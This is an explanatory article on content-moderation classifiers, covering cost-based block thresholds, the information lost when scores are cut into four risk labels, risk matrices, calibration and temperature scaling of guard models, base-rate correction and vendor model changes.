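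In moderation, the size of the possible harm corresponds to the prize. A developer who sees likelihood only as "low" or "medium" may choose a strict setting for "dangerous content" because the category sounds serious, without thinking much about how often the filter is wrong. That could be right if a miss would be terrible. But if the filter raises many false alarms in that category, the developer would probably take them more seriously after seeing a number instead of a label.

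### Overruling a confident AI

People may resist an AI's verdict when it is an accusation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as car accidents and hospital stays were lies. Each account came with a fictitious AI's verdict, shown on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own verdict on an identical slider. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for the others.

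When the AI labeled an account a lie, people moved the slider an average of 19 points toward the truth, but they moved it only about 5 points toward a lie when the AI labeled an account true. They also moved further away from a "lie" label when the AI was more confident.

Some of that last effect may be arithmetic. Someone who always moved the slider halfway back to zero would change a score of −10 by 5 points and a score of −50 by 25, without being any more suspicious of the more confident verdict. Someone who moved it from −45 to −20 would still be rating the writer as lying. But arithmetic can't easily explain the whole effect, because the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, grew with the AI's confidence only when it made an accusation.

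The participants' changes also made the accurate AI's answers worse. The researchers measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen lie looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen true account. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The accurate AI scored 0.90 by itself, but people using it scored only 0.76. People using the inaccurate AI scored 0.57, not significantly better than the 0.54 it scored by itself.

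Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest, dislike accusing them and overrate their own ability to spot lies. Calling a comment harassment is also an accusation, so moderators might resist a "high" label for similar reasons. In contrast, Wikipedia's moderators undid more edits when a flag appeared, but they had chosen to use the flags, and undoing a bad edit is less personal than calling someone a liar. Participants in the lie-detection study saw only a slider, so the result may not apply to word labels.

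Nobody overrules an automatic threshold, so it keeps the classifier's accuracy and all its mistakes. People are very poor at spotting lies, but a moderator can often tell from a comment itself whether it is abusive, so this lie-detection study does not show that developers should stop using reviewers. *Lost in Moderation* notes that Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective API, discourages full automation because classifiers make mistakes.

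Showing more detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

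Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for the group without uncertainty information. Scoring each step made people check less. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The single score, which is most like a moderation label, had no significant effect on agreement or checking, but it made people less confident in their own answers.

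None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it, and the differences weren't significant. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately kept cases in which the AI was confident and wrong. The three displays used different ways of estimating uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in behavior.

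If a tool highlights the worst words in a comment, moderators might agree with it more often without making better decisions. Developers choosing a threshold can't look up a single right answer, so they need to check their choice by running the filter on a sample of their own comments. A vendor that adds detailed confidence information to its settings page should find out whether developers still run this test, because a page that looks thorough could persuade them that they don't need to.

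## What is lost when a score is cut into four levels

A developer can work out the best block threshold before looking at any labels, using the same rule as for the school board comment. If the classifier is well calibrated and correct decisions cost nothing, blocking a comment with a score of p is cheaper than allowing it when

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss is the cost of a miss. This is the earlier cutoff of 1 ÷ (1 + λ) with the two costs written separately.

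Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version of this rule and showed that only the ratio of the costs matters. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.167. Because the threshold can be far below 50%, a bank in Elkan's example can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated p already reflects it.

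It's easy to get the costs wrong. Elkan criticizes a well-known loan data set that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, even though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. Similarly, a developer who counts lost advertising as a cost of blocking benign comments should also count it as a cost of blocking harmful ones. The formula still works if C_FA is the extra cost of blocking a benign comment instead of allowing it, and C_miss is the extra cost of allowing a harmful comment instead of blocking it.

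The cost of a mistake also varies between comments in the same category. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) argue that mistakes on clear-cut content are worse than mistakes on borderline content. They found that a model with a 5% error rate could have a cost-weighted error rate of 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on borderline items. A developer who sets one threshold per category is using an average cost ratio, so the threshold they choose as best is only approximate.

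### Thresholds that the menu doesn't offer

If one of the filter's cut points falls on the best threshold, the label is as useful as the score for this decision. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that someone with a fixed cost ratio only needs to know whether each score is above or below the threshold.

Four levels have three cut points, so they exactly suit three cost ratios. With four equal bands, the ratios would be these.

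| Setting | Blocks from | Best if one miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|
| Block low and above | 0.25 | 3 false alarms |
| Block medium and above | 0.5 | 1 false alarm |
| Block high | 0.75 | a third of a false alarm |

A developer who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm wants a threshold of 0.33. Blocking from 0.25 instead would be a small mistake, because the extra comments it blocks are close calls. On average, the added harm from blocking one of them rather than allowing it is at most a quarter of the harm of a false alarm.

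The mistake can be much larger when the best threshold is below the lowest cut point. Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the best threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. In Google's samples, the "negligible" level reaches at least 0.229, and the strictest setting only blocks comments rated "low" or higher. No setting blocks a comment because its likelihood is between 0.05 and about 0.23, although the filter might block some of those comments for severity.

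If 1,000 comments each have a 0.15 chance of being harmful, about 150 are harmful and 850 are benign. Counting each harmful comment allowed as a loss of 19 units and each benign comment blocked as a loss of 1, allowing them all gives a loss of 150 × 19 = 2,850 units, and blocking them all gives a loss of 850. A filter that labels them "negligible" allows them, so the developer loses 2,000 more units than if it had blocked them.

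Suppose the "negligible" label covers 1,000 comments with a 0.15 chance of being harmful and 99,000 with a 0.001 chance. Blocking all 100,000 would produce a loss of 99,751 units, compared with 4,731 for allowing them all. With the scores, the developer could block only the 1,000 riskier comments, reducing the loss to 2,731. Even scores rounded to one decimal place, as Google's guide describes them, would be enough to separate the two groups, because 0.15 would appear as 0.1 or 0.2 and 0.001 as 0.0.

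### Which comments to send to a reviewer

Many sites can also ask a person to decide, which changes the thresholds. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, studied this choice with penalties of 5 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a human review. If p is the probability that a comment is harmful, the expected penalty is 5p for allowing it and 1 − p for removing it. When p is between 0.1 and 0.5, both exceed 0.5, so review has the lowest expected penalty.

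With these costs, review saves the most on comments that score 0.167, the threshold for choosing between allowing and removing. It saves nothing on a comment with an even chance of being harmful, because removing that comment costs no more than reviewing it. A developer might send reviewers the comments labeled "medium" because the classifier is least sure about those. If "medium" covers scores around 0.5 and "negligible" extends past 0.167, reviewers would be getting the wrong comments.

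Yadav compared ways of choosing comments for review, using 142,658 comments that people had rated for toxicity. The test treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as its chance of being harmful. Each method's score summarized its errors, weighted by severity, over all possible sizes of review queue, with lower scores better. Choosing the comments closest to the threshold scored 0.504, and choosing at random scored 0.546. Choosing those closest to an even chance of being harmful scored 0.554, slightly worse than random. The result depends on how severe each type of error is considered to be. If a site considered missing a harmful comment and flagging a harmless one equally bad, its threshold would be 0.5, and sending "medium" comments to review might be sensible.

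### Three sources of error

Labels also affect people who use them to estimate how much content is harmful. Let r be the chance of harm that a reader has in mind for a label, and let m be the true average for comments with that label. A common way to score such an estimate is to square the difference between r and what happened, counting a harmful comment as 1 and a benign one as 0. For a comment with probability p, the expected squared error is

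p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

Averaged over all the comments with that label, this becomes

mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p + (m − r)²

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a general version of this result. For example, "high" might cover scores spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, while a reader takes it to mean 0.7.

| Part of the error | Cause | Size |
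|---|---|---|
| Mean of p(1 − p) | Even the exact score doesn't settle whether a comment is harmful | 0.087 |
| Variance of p | The label covers comments with different scores | 0.003 |
| (m − r)² | The reader takes an average of 0.9 to be 0.7 | 0.040 |

This reader's 20-point error causes about twelve times as much loss as the coarseness of the label. A wider label loses slightly more. If its scores are spread evenly over a width w, the loss is w² ÷ 12, which is 0.0075 for a width of 0.3. A label would have to cover more than two thirds of the scale to lose as much as the 20-point error does.

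Misreadings of that size happen. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favorable (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). If he assumed a chance above 50%, the misreading alone added more than 0.04 to his expected error.

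A vendor could reduce misreading by publishing the average chance of harm for each label, but the labels would be just as coarse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an extreme example in which half the items have a 0.9 chance, half have a 0.1 chance, and a model gives every item 0.5. That score is correct on average, but its mean squared error is 0.16 higher than if the model gave each item its own chance. Better information can reduce even the error that remains when people know the exact score. A classifier that reads the whole thread might recognize a "threat" as banter about a chess match.

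Squared error is a poor guide to how much a label harms a particular developer's decisions. If the scores in a "negligible" band from 0 to 0.23 are spread evenly, the band's coarseness adds only 0.004 to the mean squared error. That band still led to harmful decisions for the developer whose threshold was 0.05. Someone with a threshold of 0.5 who reads 0.9 as 0.7 makes a larger squared error but will block the comment either way.

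### What forecasters lost by rounding

Friedman and colleagues measured the loss from making real forecasts coarser. They used 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency.

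The researchers divided the probability scale into bands and rounded each forecast to the middle of its band. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then calculated how much the rounding increased the average squared error on each question.

| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
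| ODNI's seven ranges | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 5.9% | 17.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 15.0% | 48.6% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most. Their percentage losses were large partly because their errors were small to begin with. A correct forecast of 98% has a squared error of 0.0004, and rounding it to 83.3% raises the error to 0.028, about 70 times as much. A few such questions can raise the average loss. The superforecasters' median loss with three bands was 54.7%.

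With four equal bands, the average loss across all forecasters would probably fall between the 1.9% for seven bands and the 11.8% for three.

The position of the cut points also mattered. ODNI's scale and the seven equal bands have the same number of levels, but ODNI's scale reduced the accuracy of the superforecasters' forecasts much less. Its bands at each end are only about five percentage points wide, so it keeps more detail in forecasts that are nearly certain. On most sites, nearly all content is benign and should score close to zero, so a moderation vendor could probably help more by adding a cut point near 0.05 than by dividing "medium" in two.

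The loss would probably be larger with real words than these figures suggest, because the figures leave out misreading. Nobody in the study read a word label; the researchers replaced each forecast with a number, which assumes that the reader interprets the label correctly.

### When four levels are enough

The commercial model that Yadav tested gave nearly the same score each time it rated the same comment, with a standard deviation of only 0.009 across five runs. Random variation of that size adds about 0.00008 to the squared error, while a level 0.3 wide, with scores spread evenly across it, adds 0.0075, over 90 times as much. Defenders of coarse levels argue that the finer digits of a score are mostly noise, which was a reasonable worry about intelligence analysts but didn't hold for this model. The model was badly calibrated, but cutting its scores into levels wouldn't correct that.

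Other classifiers may be noisier. If scores for the same comment typically varied by 0.07 or more, the noise would add at least about as much error as cutting the scale into four equal bands. The extra digits would then be less useful, but removing them wouldn't improve the remaining information.

Rounding can improve scores that are too extreme. For forecasts below 14% or above 86%, Friedman and colleagues found that rounding to seven equal bands reduced the median error by 0.5%, although it raised the mean error by 3.4%. Many forecasters had been overconfident, and rounding moved a forecast of 100% down to 93%. The superforecasters did not get this benefit. Rounding might also help a classifier that often gives harmless comments scores of 0.99, but a vendor that knew this could adjust the scores directly and keep their order.

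The useful number of levels also depends on who is judging. For each person, Friedman and colleagues estimated the smallest number of equal bands that caused no detectable loss. Superforecasters averaged 11.3. For an average man outside that group, one of their statistical models implies about 3.6, so four levels might be enough for him. These estimates are probably too low for people who made few forecasts, because a small loss is harder to detect in a small sample. An hour of training raised the number, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

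The better argument for using only a few levels is that a moderation team can take only a few actions on a comment. With Yadav's costs, a team that can allow, review or remove needs three levels, with cut points at 0.1 and 0.5, and a fourth would not improve its decisions. Three levels would be easy to explain to new staff and would lead to the same decisions as the full scores, provided that the scores are calibrated and the costs don't change.

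A vendor can't choose cut points that suit all of its customers, because the same classifier errors do different amounts of harm in a children's game and on a news site. Four levels work well when the customer sets the cut points, or when errors do similar harm across a vendor's customers. Otherwise, the customer needs the score.

### Combining likelihood and severity

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical risk matrices, grids that combine likelihood and severity into one label, can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

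The problem comes from the shape of the grid. If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, comments with likelihood and severity scores of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.9 all have a risk of 0.09. On a graph, comments of equal risk lie along a curve, which cuts through the grid's straight-sided cells. One cell can therefore contain some comments that are riskier than those in the next cell and others that are less risky.

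Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if everything rated "high" must be riskier than everything rated "low", no "high" cell can share a side with a "low" cell, so the matrix needs at least three ratings. Cox also requires that a small change can't move a risk straight from "low" to "high", and that equal risks get equal ratings as far as the grid allows. Only one three-by-three matrix with three ratings meets all these conditions.

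| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | low | medium | high |
| **Medium likelihood** | low | medium | medium |
| **Low likelihood** | low | low | low |

The comment about paying the school board a visit, which had a low likelihood and a high severity, would be rated "low", and so would an obvious but mild insult. But if the threat has a 10% chance of being real and would be 50 times as bad as the insult, which is 90% certain, the threat carries over five times the risk. Even a matrix that follows Cox's rules can leave the riskier comment at the back of the review queue.

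Google's SEVERITY method works like a matrix with only two ratings, because it blocks a response if either the likelihood label or the severity label reaches the threshold. Suppose the cut points were 0.5 for likelihood and 0.3 for severity, and risk were likelihood multiplied by severity. The filter would block a response with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.05, which has a risk of 0.03. It would allow one with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.28, which has a risk of 0.126, about four times as high. This is a flaw only if the developer cares about this measure of risk, which is itself a simplification.

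Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when more likely hazards tend to be less severe. Suppose each comment's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, and risk is their product. A two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5, rating a comment "medium" if one score is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. A comment with scores of 0.7 and 0.05 is "medium", with a risk of 0.035, while one with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 is "low", with a risk of 0.14. Every "medium" comment here is less risky than every "low" one.

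Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infection risks from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still put the real risks in the right order between categories. The researchers found reversals only after they added hypothetical hazards that fitted the same pattern. However, the "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

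*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends using numbers throughout. That advice is easier to follow in content moderation than in most fields, because many classifiers already produce numbers. Cox's worst case may also be less common there. Likelihood and severity tend to rise together in Google's few sample ratings, though the sample is far too small to be sure.

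*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes how weather forecasters can keep the matrix and avoid some of its mistakes. Its example is a system that starts to issue warnings when the chance of dangerous rain reaches 10%. If the system treats moderate, severe and extreme rain separately, a 9% chance of each produces no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Yet an 11% chance of moderate rain, with no chance of anything worse, does produce one. Taggart and Wilke instead ask forecasters for the chance of "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", and then use the highest warning level that results.

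A moderation service could do the same by estimating the probabilities that a comment is at least mildly, at least moderately, and severely harmful. Developers can't calculate these from Google's current ratings, which include only one likelihood score and one severity score for each category.

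## Whether the score behind a label matches how often content is harmful

The rule for choosing a block threshold works only if the scores are calibrated. If only 40% of comments that score 0.8 are harmful, a developer who trusts the scores will block far too many.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). They group items into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of items that are harmful, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

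ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |s_b − h_b|

N is the total number of items, so if a classifier scores 1,000 comments, N is 1,000. Each bin b contains n_b items, s_b is their average score, and h_b is the share that are harmful.

| Scores | Comments | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Gap × share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 600 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
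| 0.67 to 1 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12, so the scores are off by 12 percentage points on average. Real tests use more bins, often 10 or 15.

Most studies of moderation models use a variant that compares the model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is correct. For example, a comment that scores 0.1 is classified as benign with a confidence of 0.9.

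A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not be useful. If it gave every comment the base rate as its score, its ECE would be zero, but its scores wouldn't distinguish harmful comments from harmless ones.

### Temperature scaling

Most moderation models are overconfident, and the usual correction is temperature scaling. It divides the model's logits, the raw numbers behind its probabilities, by a single number T, the temperature. For a yes-or-no verdict, that is the same as taking the T-th root of the odds:

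new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

For example, a score of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. Setting T = 3 replaces those odds with their cube root, about 2.67 to 1, which is a score of 0.73.

| Old score | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New score when T = 3 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Engineers choose T using items that people have already labeled. They pick the value that minimizes the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This average penalizes confident mistakes most.

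Taking a root of the odds keeps the comments in the same order, because larger odds have a larger root. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, and every root of 1 is 1, so that score stays the same and no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 changes. *UniGuard* (2026), which uses temperature scaling as a comparison method, also states that this scaling does not change predicted classes.

Scaling can change labels, though. If "high" starts at 0.8, the comment that scored 0.95 is no longer "high" after scaling. A site that blocks only "high" comments would then block fewer comments, unless someone lowered the cut point from 0.8 to 0.61.

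### Ten models on one test

Hu built Safety-Flag from about 1,400 English items, about 200 from each of seven public benchmarks. The items include ordinary harmful requests, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, moral judgments, jailbreaks and veiled insults about groups. Hu tested six general-purpose models on all the items and four dedicated guard models on all but the moral judgments. For each general-purpose model, Hu fitted a temperature on half the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits.

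| General-purpose model | ECE before scaling | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.125 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.169 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.198 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

Among the five models Hu ranked, expected calibration error (ECE) on the full set of items ranged from 0.127 for OLMo to 0.368 for Llama. Hu left out Qwen2.5-32B because its runs weren't fully comparable. Fitting one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

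OLMo misses 54% of harmful items, so its low ECE is a poor reason to choose it. Llama flags 85% of benign items, but its ECE on harmful items was only 0.030, because a model that flags nearly everything is nearly always right about harmful items. Its ECE on benign items was 0.730. Temperature scaling moves every score toward 0.5, while Llama's scores mostly need to be lowered, which may be why Llama still had the largest error after scaling.

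Hu also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities computed from the logits, but worse at separating correct verdicts from mistakes. A team that wants to send doubtful items to a reviewer needs that separation more than calibration. When Hu removed the half of the items that each model was least sure about, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Temperature scaling can't improve these results because it doesn't change the order of the items by confidence.

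The guard models were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model and raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed a lot of harmful content.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
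| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were content it wasn't built to detect. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks. Excluding the overlapping benchmarks, the guards' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13.

Five of the six general-purpose models had a lower ECE after scaling than any of the guards had without scaling. Scaling would probably help the guards too, so a developer shouldn't conclude that general-purpose models are better calibrated. But scaling with a few hundred labeled items seems to affect calibration more than the choice between the two kinds of model.

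### Why a good result may not carry over

Hu fitted and tested each temperature on items from the same benchmarks. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that the correction works much less well on unfamiliar content. They tested nine guard models on twelve sets of prompts and responses. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). ECE also varied widely between sets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

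Liu and colleagues then fitted each model's temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and used it on all the others. WildGuard's average calibration error for prompts barely changed, from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's average for responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A temperature fitted on 100 items from the same source as the test set worked better than the one from XSTest. A small sample of a site's own comments is therefore probably more useful to a developer than a large public benchmark.

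Newer guard models aren't always better calibrated than older ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how well a text fits the label "safe" and how well it fits "unsafe", then compares the two. Its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 8.75% over seven test sets, the lowest of 13 models, but ranged from 1.9% to 16.0% depending on the test set. The older Llama Guard 3 came second with an average of 9.51%. The newer Qwen3Guard 8B averaged 13.84%, although it was the best of the 13 at ranking harmful items above benign ones.

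Calibration figures from different studies aren't safe to compare, even for the same model and benchmark. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, Liu and colleagues reported an expected calibration error of 19.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues reported 8.0%. The two teams may have prepared the data or run the model differently.

Another approach is to train a second model to predict whether the guard's verdict is correct. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best pairing of a guard and a second model still had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206 on 13 datasets that the second model hadn't seen in training.

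Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can push almost all their scores to the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one that put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. If a vendor divided those scores into four levels, almost nothing would be labeled "low" or "medium". A guard that gave only a verdict had an expected calibration error (the average gap between its scores and how often content was harmful) of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after its scores were adjusted with a single fitted temperature parameter.

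In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate a different probability, the chance that a chatbot's response will turn out unsafe when the chatbot has written only the first few tokens (words or parts of words). To get a training target, they had the chatbot finish each response 16 times and counted how many a judge model labeled unsafe. ProbGuard's average ECE was 71.9% lower than that of the best existing method, but most of the methods it beat were built to classify text, not to forecast how it would continue. Because the target comes from the judge model, ProbGuard is calibrated to how often that model labels responses unsafe, which may differ from how often they are harmful.

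### The same label on a site where harm is rare

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of harmful items and 2% of benign items "high". On a balanced test of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign items, it labels 920 items "high", and 900 of those (98%) are harmful.

Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments, of which 0.5% are harmful. Its classifier labels 450 of the 500 harmful comments "high", along with 1,990 of the 99,500 benign ones. So 18% of the comments labeled "high" (450 of 2,440) are harmful.

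A developer who knows both base rates can correct a score for the change. If π is the base rate in the test and π′ is the base rate on the site, then

new odds = old odds × [π′ ÷ (1 − π′)] ÷ [π ÷ (1 − π)]

This follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that an item with a given score is harmful are the odds before scoring, multiplied by how many times more often harmful items get that score than benign ones do. The formula replaces the test's starting odds with the site's. In the example, "high" is 45 times as common among harmful items as among benign ones (90% ÷ 2%), so the odds are 45 to 1 on the balanced test. On the site they are 45 × 0.005 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.23 to 1, which is again a probability of 18%.

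| Score that is calibrated on a balanced test | Chance of harm if 5% of traffic is harmful | Chance of harm if 0.5% is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 33% |

Temperature scaling can't correct for the base rate, because it can lower a score of 0.95 toward 0.5 but never below it, and the right figure here may be 0.09. An overconfident classifier tested on balanced data needs both corrections, first for temperature and then for the base rate.

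LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning its comparison into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally common. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with Perspective API's scores, which its developer normalized on a set that was half toxic. They argue that a score of 0.8 doesn't mean eight in ten readers would find a comment toxic, and that the scores don't correspond to agreement among raters at all.

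The correction assumes that the site's harmful comments resemble the test's harmful items, and likewise for the benign ones. This is often false, because researchers choose many benign test items that look dangerous. If the classifier wrongly labeled only 0.2% of the site's benign comments "high", the label would be right 69% of the time instead of 18%. The formula therefore gives a developer a warning and a rough estimate, which only checking real comments can confirm.

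ECE on live traffic can be low despite this problem. Suppose the 2,440 "high" comments have an average score of 0.95 and every other score is perfectly calibrated. Their scores overstate the chance of harm by 77 percentage points, but the ECE is only 0.019 because they make up 2.4% of comments.

### When the vendor changes the model

Even if a developer does all of this correctly, the benefit can disappear as soon as the vendor retrains the classifier. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to rescore about 100,000 sentences that other researchers had scored with it before September 2020. Each sentence was split into a prompt and a continuation. By February 2023, the number of prompts that scored above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical.

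The original researchers picked 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the scale. After rescoring, only 5,228 were still in the top quarter. If "high" had started at 0.75, about four in five sentences labelled "high" would have lost that label.

Some of that drop is a selection effect. Sentences picked for their high scores include some that the old model scored too high, and almost any new model would score those lower. The same effect should have moved sentences out of the bottom quarter, but that group nearly doubled, to 48,600. So Perspective API must have become more lenient overall, at least on this kind of text.

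The new scores may well have been more accurate, but a policy lead who counted toxic comments each month would have seen a drop unrelated to users' behavior. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement explaining some of the changes they measured, and the Perspective API team told users that it couldn't notify them of every update.

Hartmann and colleagues see the same risk in OpenAI's moderation service, where the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" can change. Developers should ask for a fixed version when a vendor offers one. Sites that still use Perspective API can score a sample of their own comments with it before it closes, then score the same comments with a replacement and compare the results.

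### Harmful according to whom

A calibration test compares scores with how often comments are actually harmful, but people often disagree about whether a comment is harmful. Suppose 100 comments each score 0.6 for harassment, and six out of ten raters call each one harassment. If the test uses the majority's answer, all 100 count as harassment and the scores are 40 percentage points too low. If it uses the answer of one rater chosen at random for each comment, about 60 count as harassment and the scores are well calibrated. Both tests are valid, so a vendor that calls its scores calibrated should say which one it used.

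Hartmann and colleagues argue that a score should reflect how much people agree, and that developers should record systematic disagreement between groups instead of averaging it away. For example, if most members of the group a comment targets find it abusive and most other readers take it as a joke, a single score calibrated to all readers would be wrong for both groups.

A classifier's scores also depend on the instructions given to its raters. Perspective API's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The model therefore learned a broader definition of toxicity than the public one.

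Strong AI models also disagree with published labels. Hu had two models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks and measured their agreement with the published labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Overall agreement was high, at 0.89 and 0.87. On the Aegis items it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. This suggests that some of the "errors" on Aegis are disputes about the labels, though 25 items is weak evidence. In a larger test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5 rated as unsafe 41% of the responses that one dataset labels safe.

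Benchmarks can also make calibration look better than it is by leaving out the hard cases. In ToxiGen, one of Hu's sources, people had rated each item's toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu dropped the items rated 3. On a real site, comments like these are the most likely to be labeled "medium".

### How a developer can check the labels

The first step is to have reviewers label a random sample of the site's own comments. Drawing a separate random sample from each risk level is more efficient than drawing one from all comments. If 0.5% of comments are harmful, a simple random sample of 1,000 will contain about five harmful ones, too few to learn much from. Reviewers should follow the site's own policy and shouldn't see the classifier's label, which can influence their decisions.

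The next step is to calculate each level's precision, the share of comments at that level that are harmful. These results are invented.

| Level | Comments in a month | Reviewed | Harmful | Precision | Estimated harmful comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 94,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 94 |
| Low | 3,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 60 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 200 | 14 | 7% | 140 |
| High | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 300 |

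At 20 seconds per comment, this takes about nine hours. The developer now knows that a comment labeled "high" on this site has a 30% chance of being harmful, and that "block medium and above" would remove about 440 harmful comments and 2,560 benign ones. If weighing missed harmful comments against blocked benign ones puts the best threshold at a 5% chance of harm, "block medium and above" is the right setting, because "medium" is above 5% and "low" is below it.

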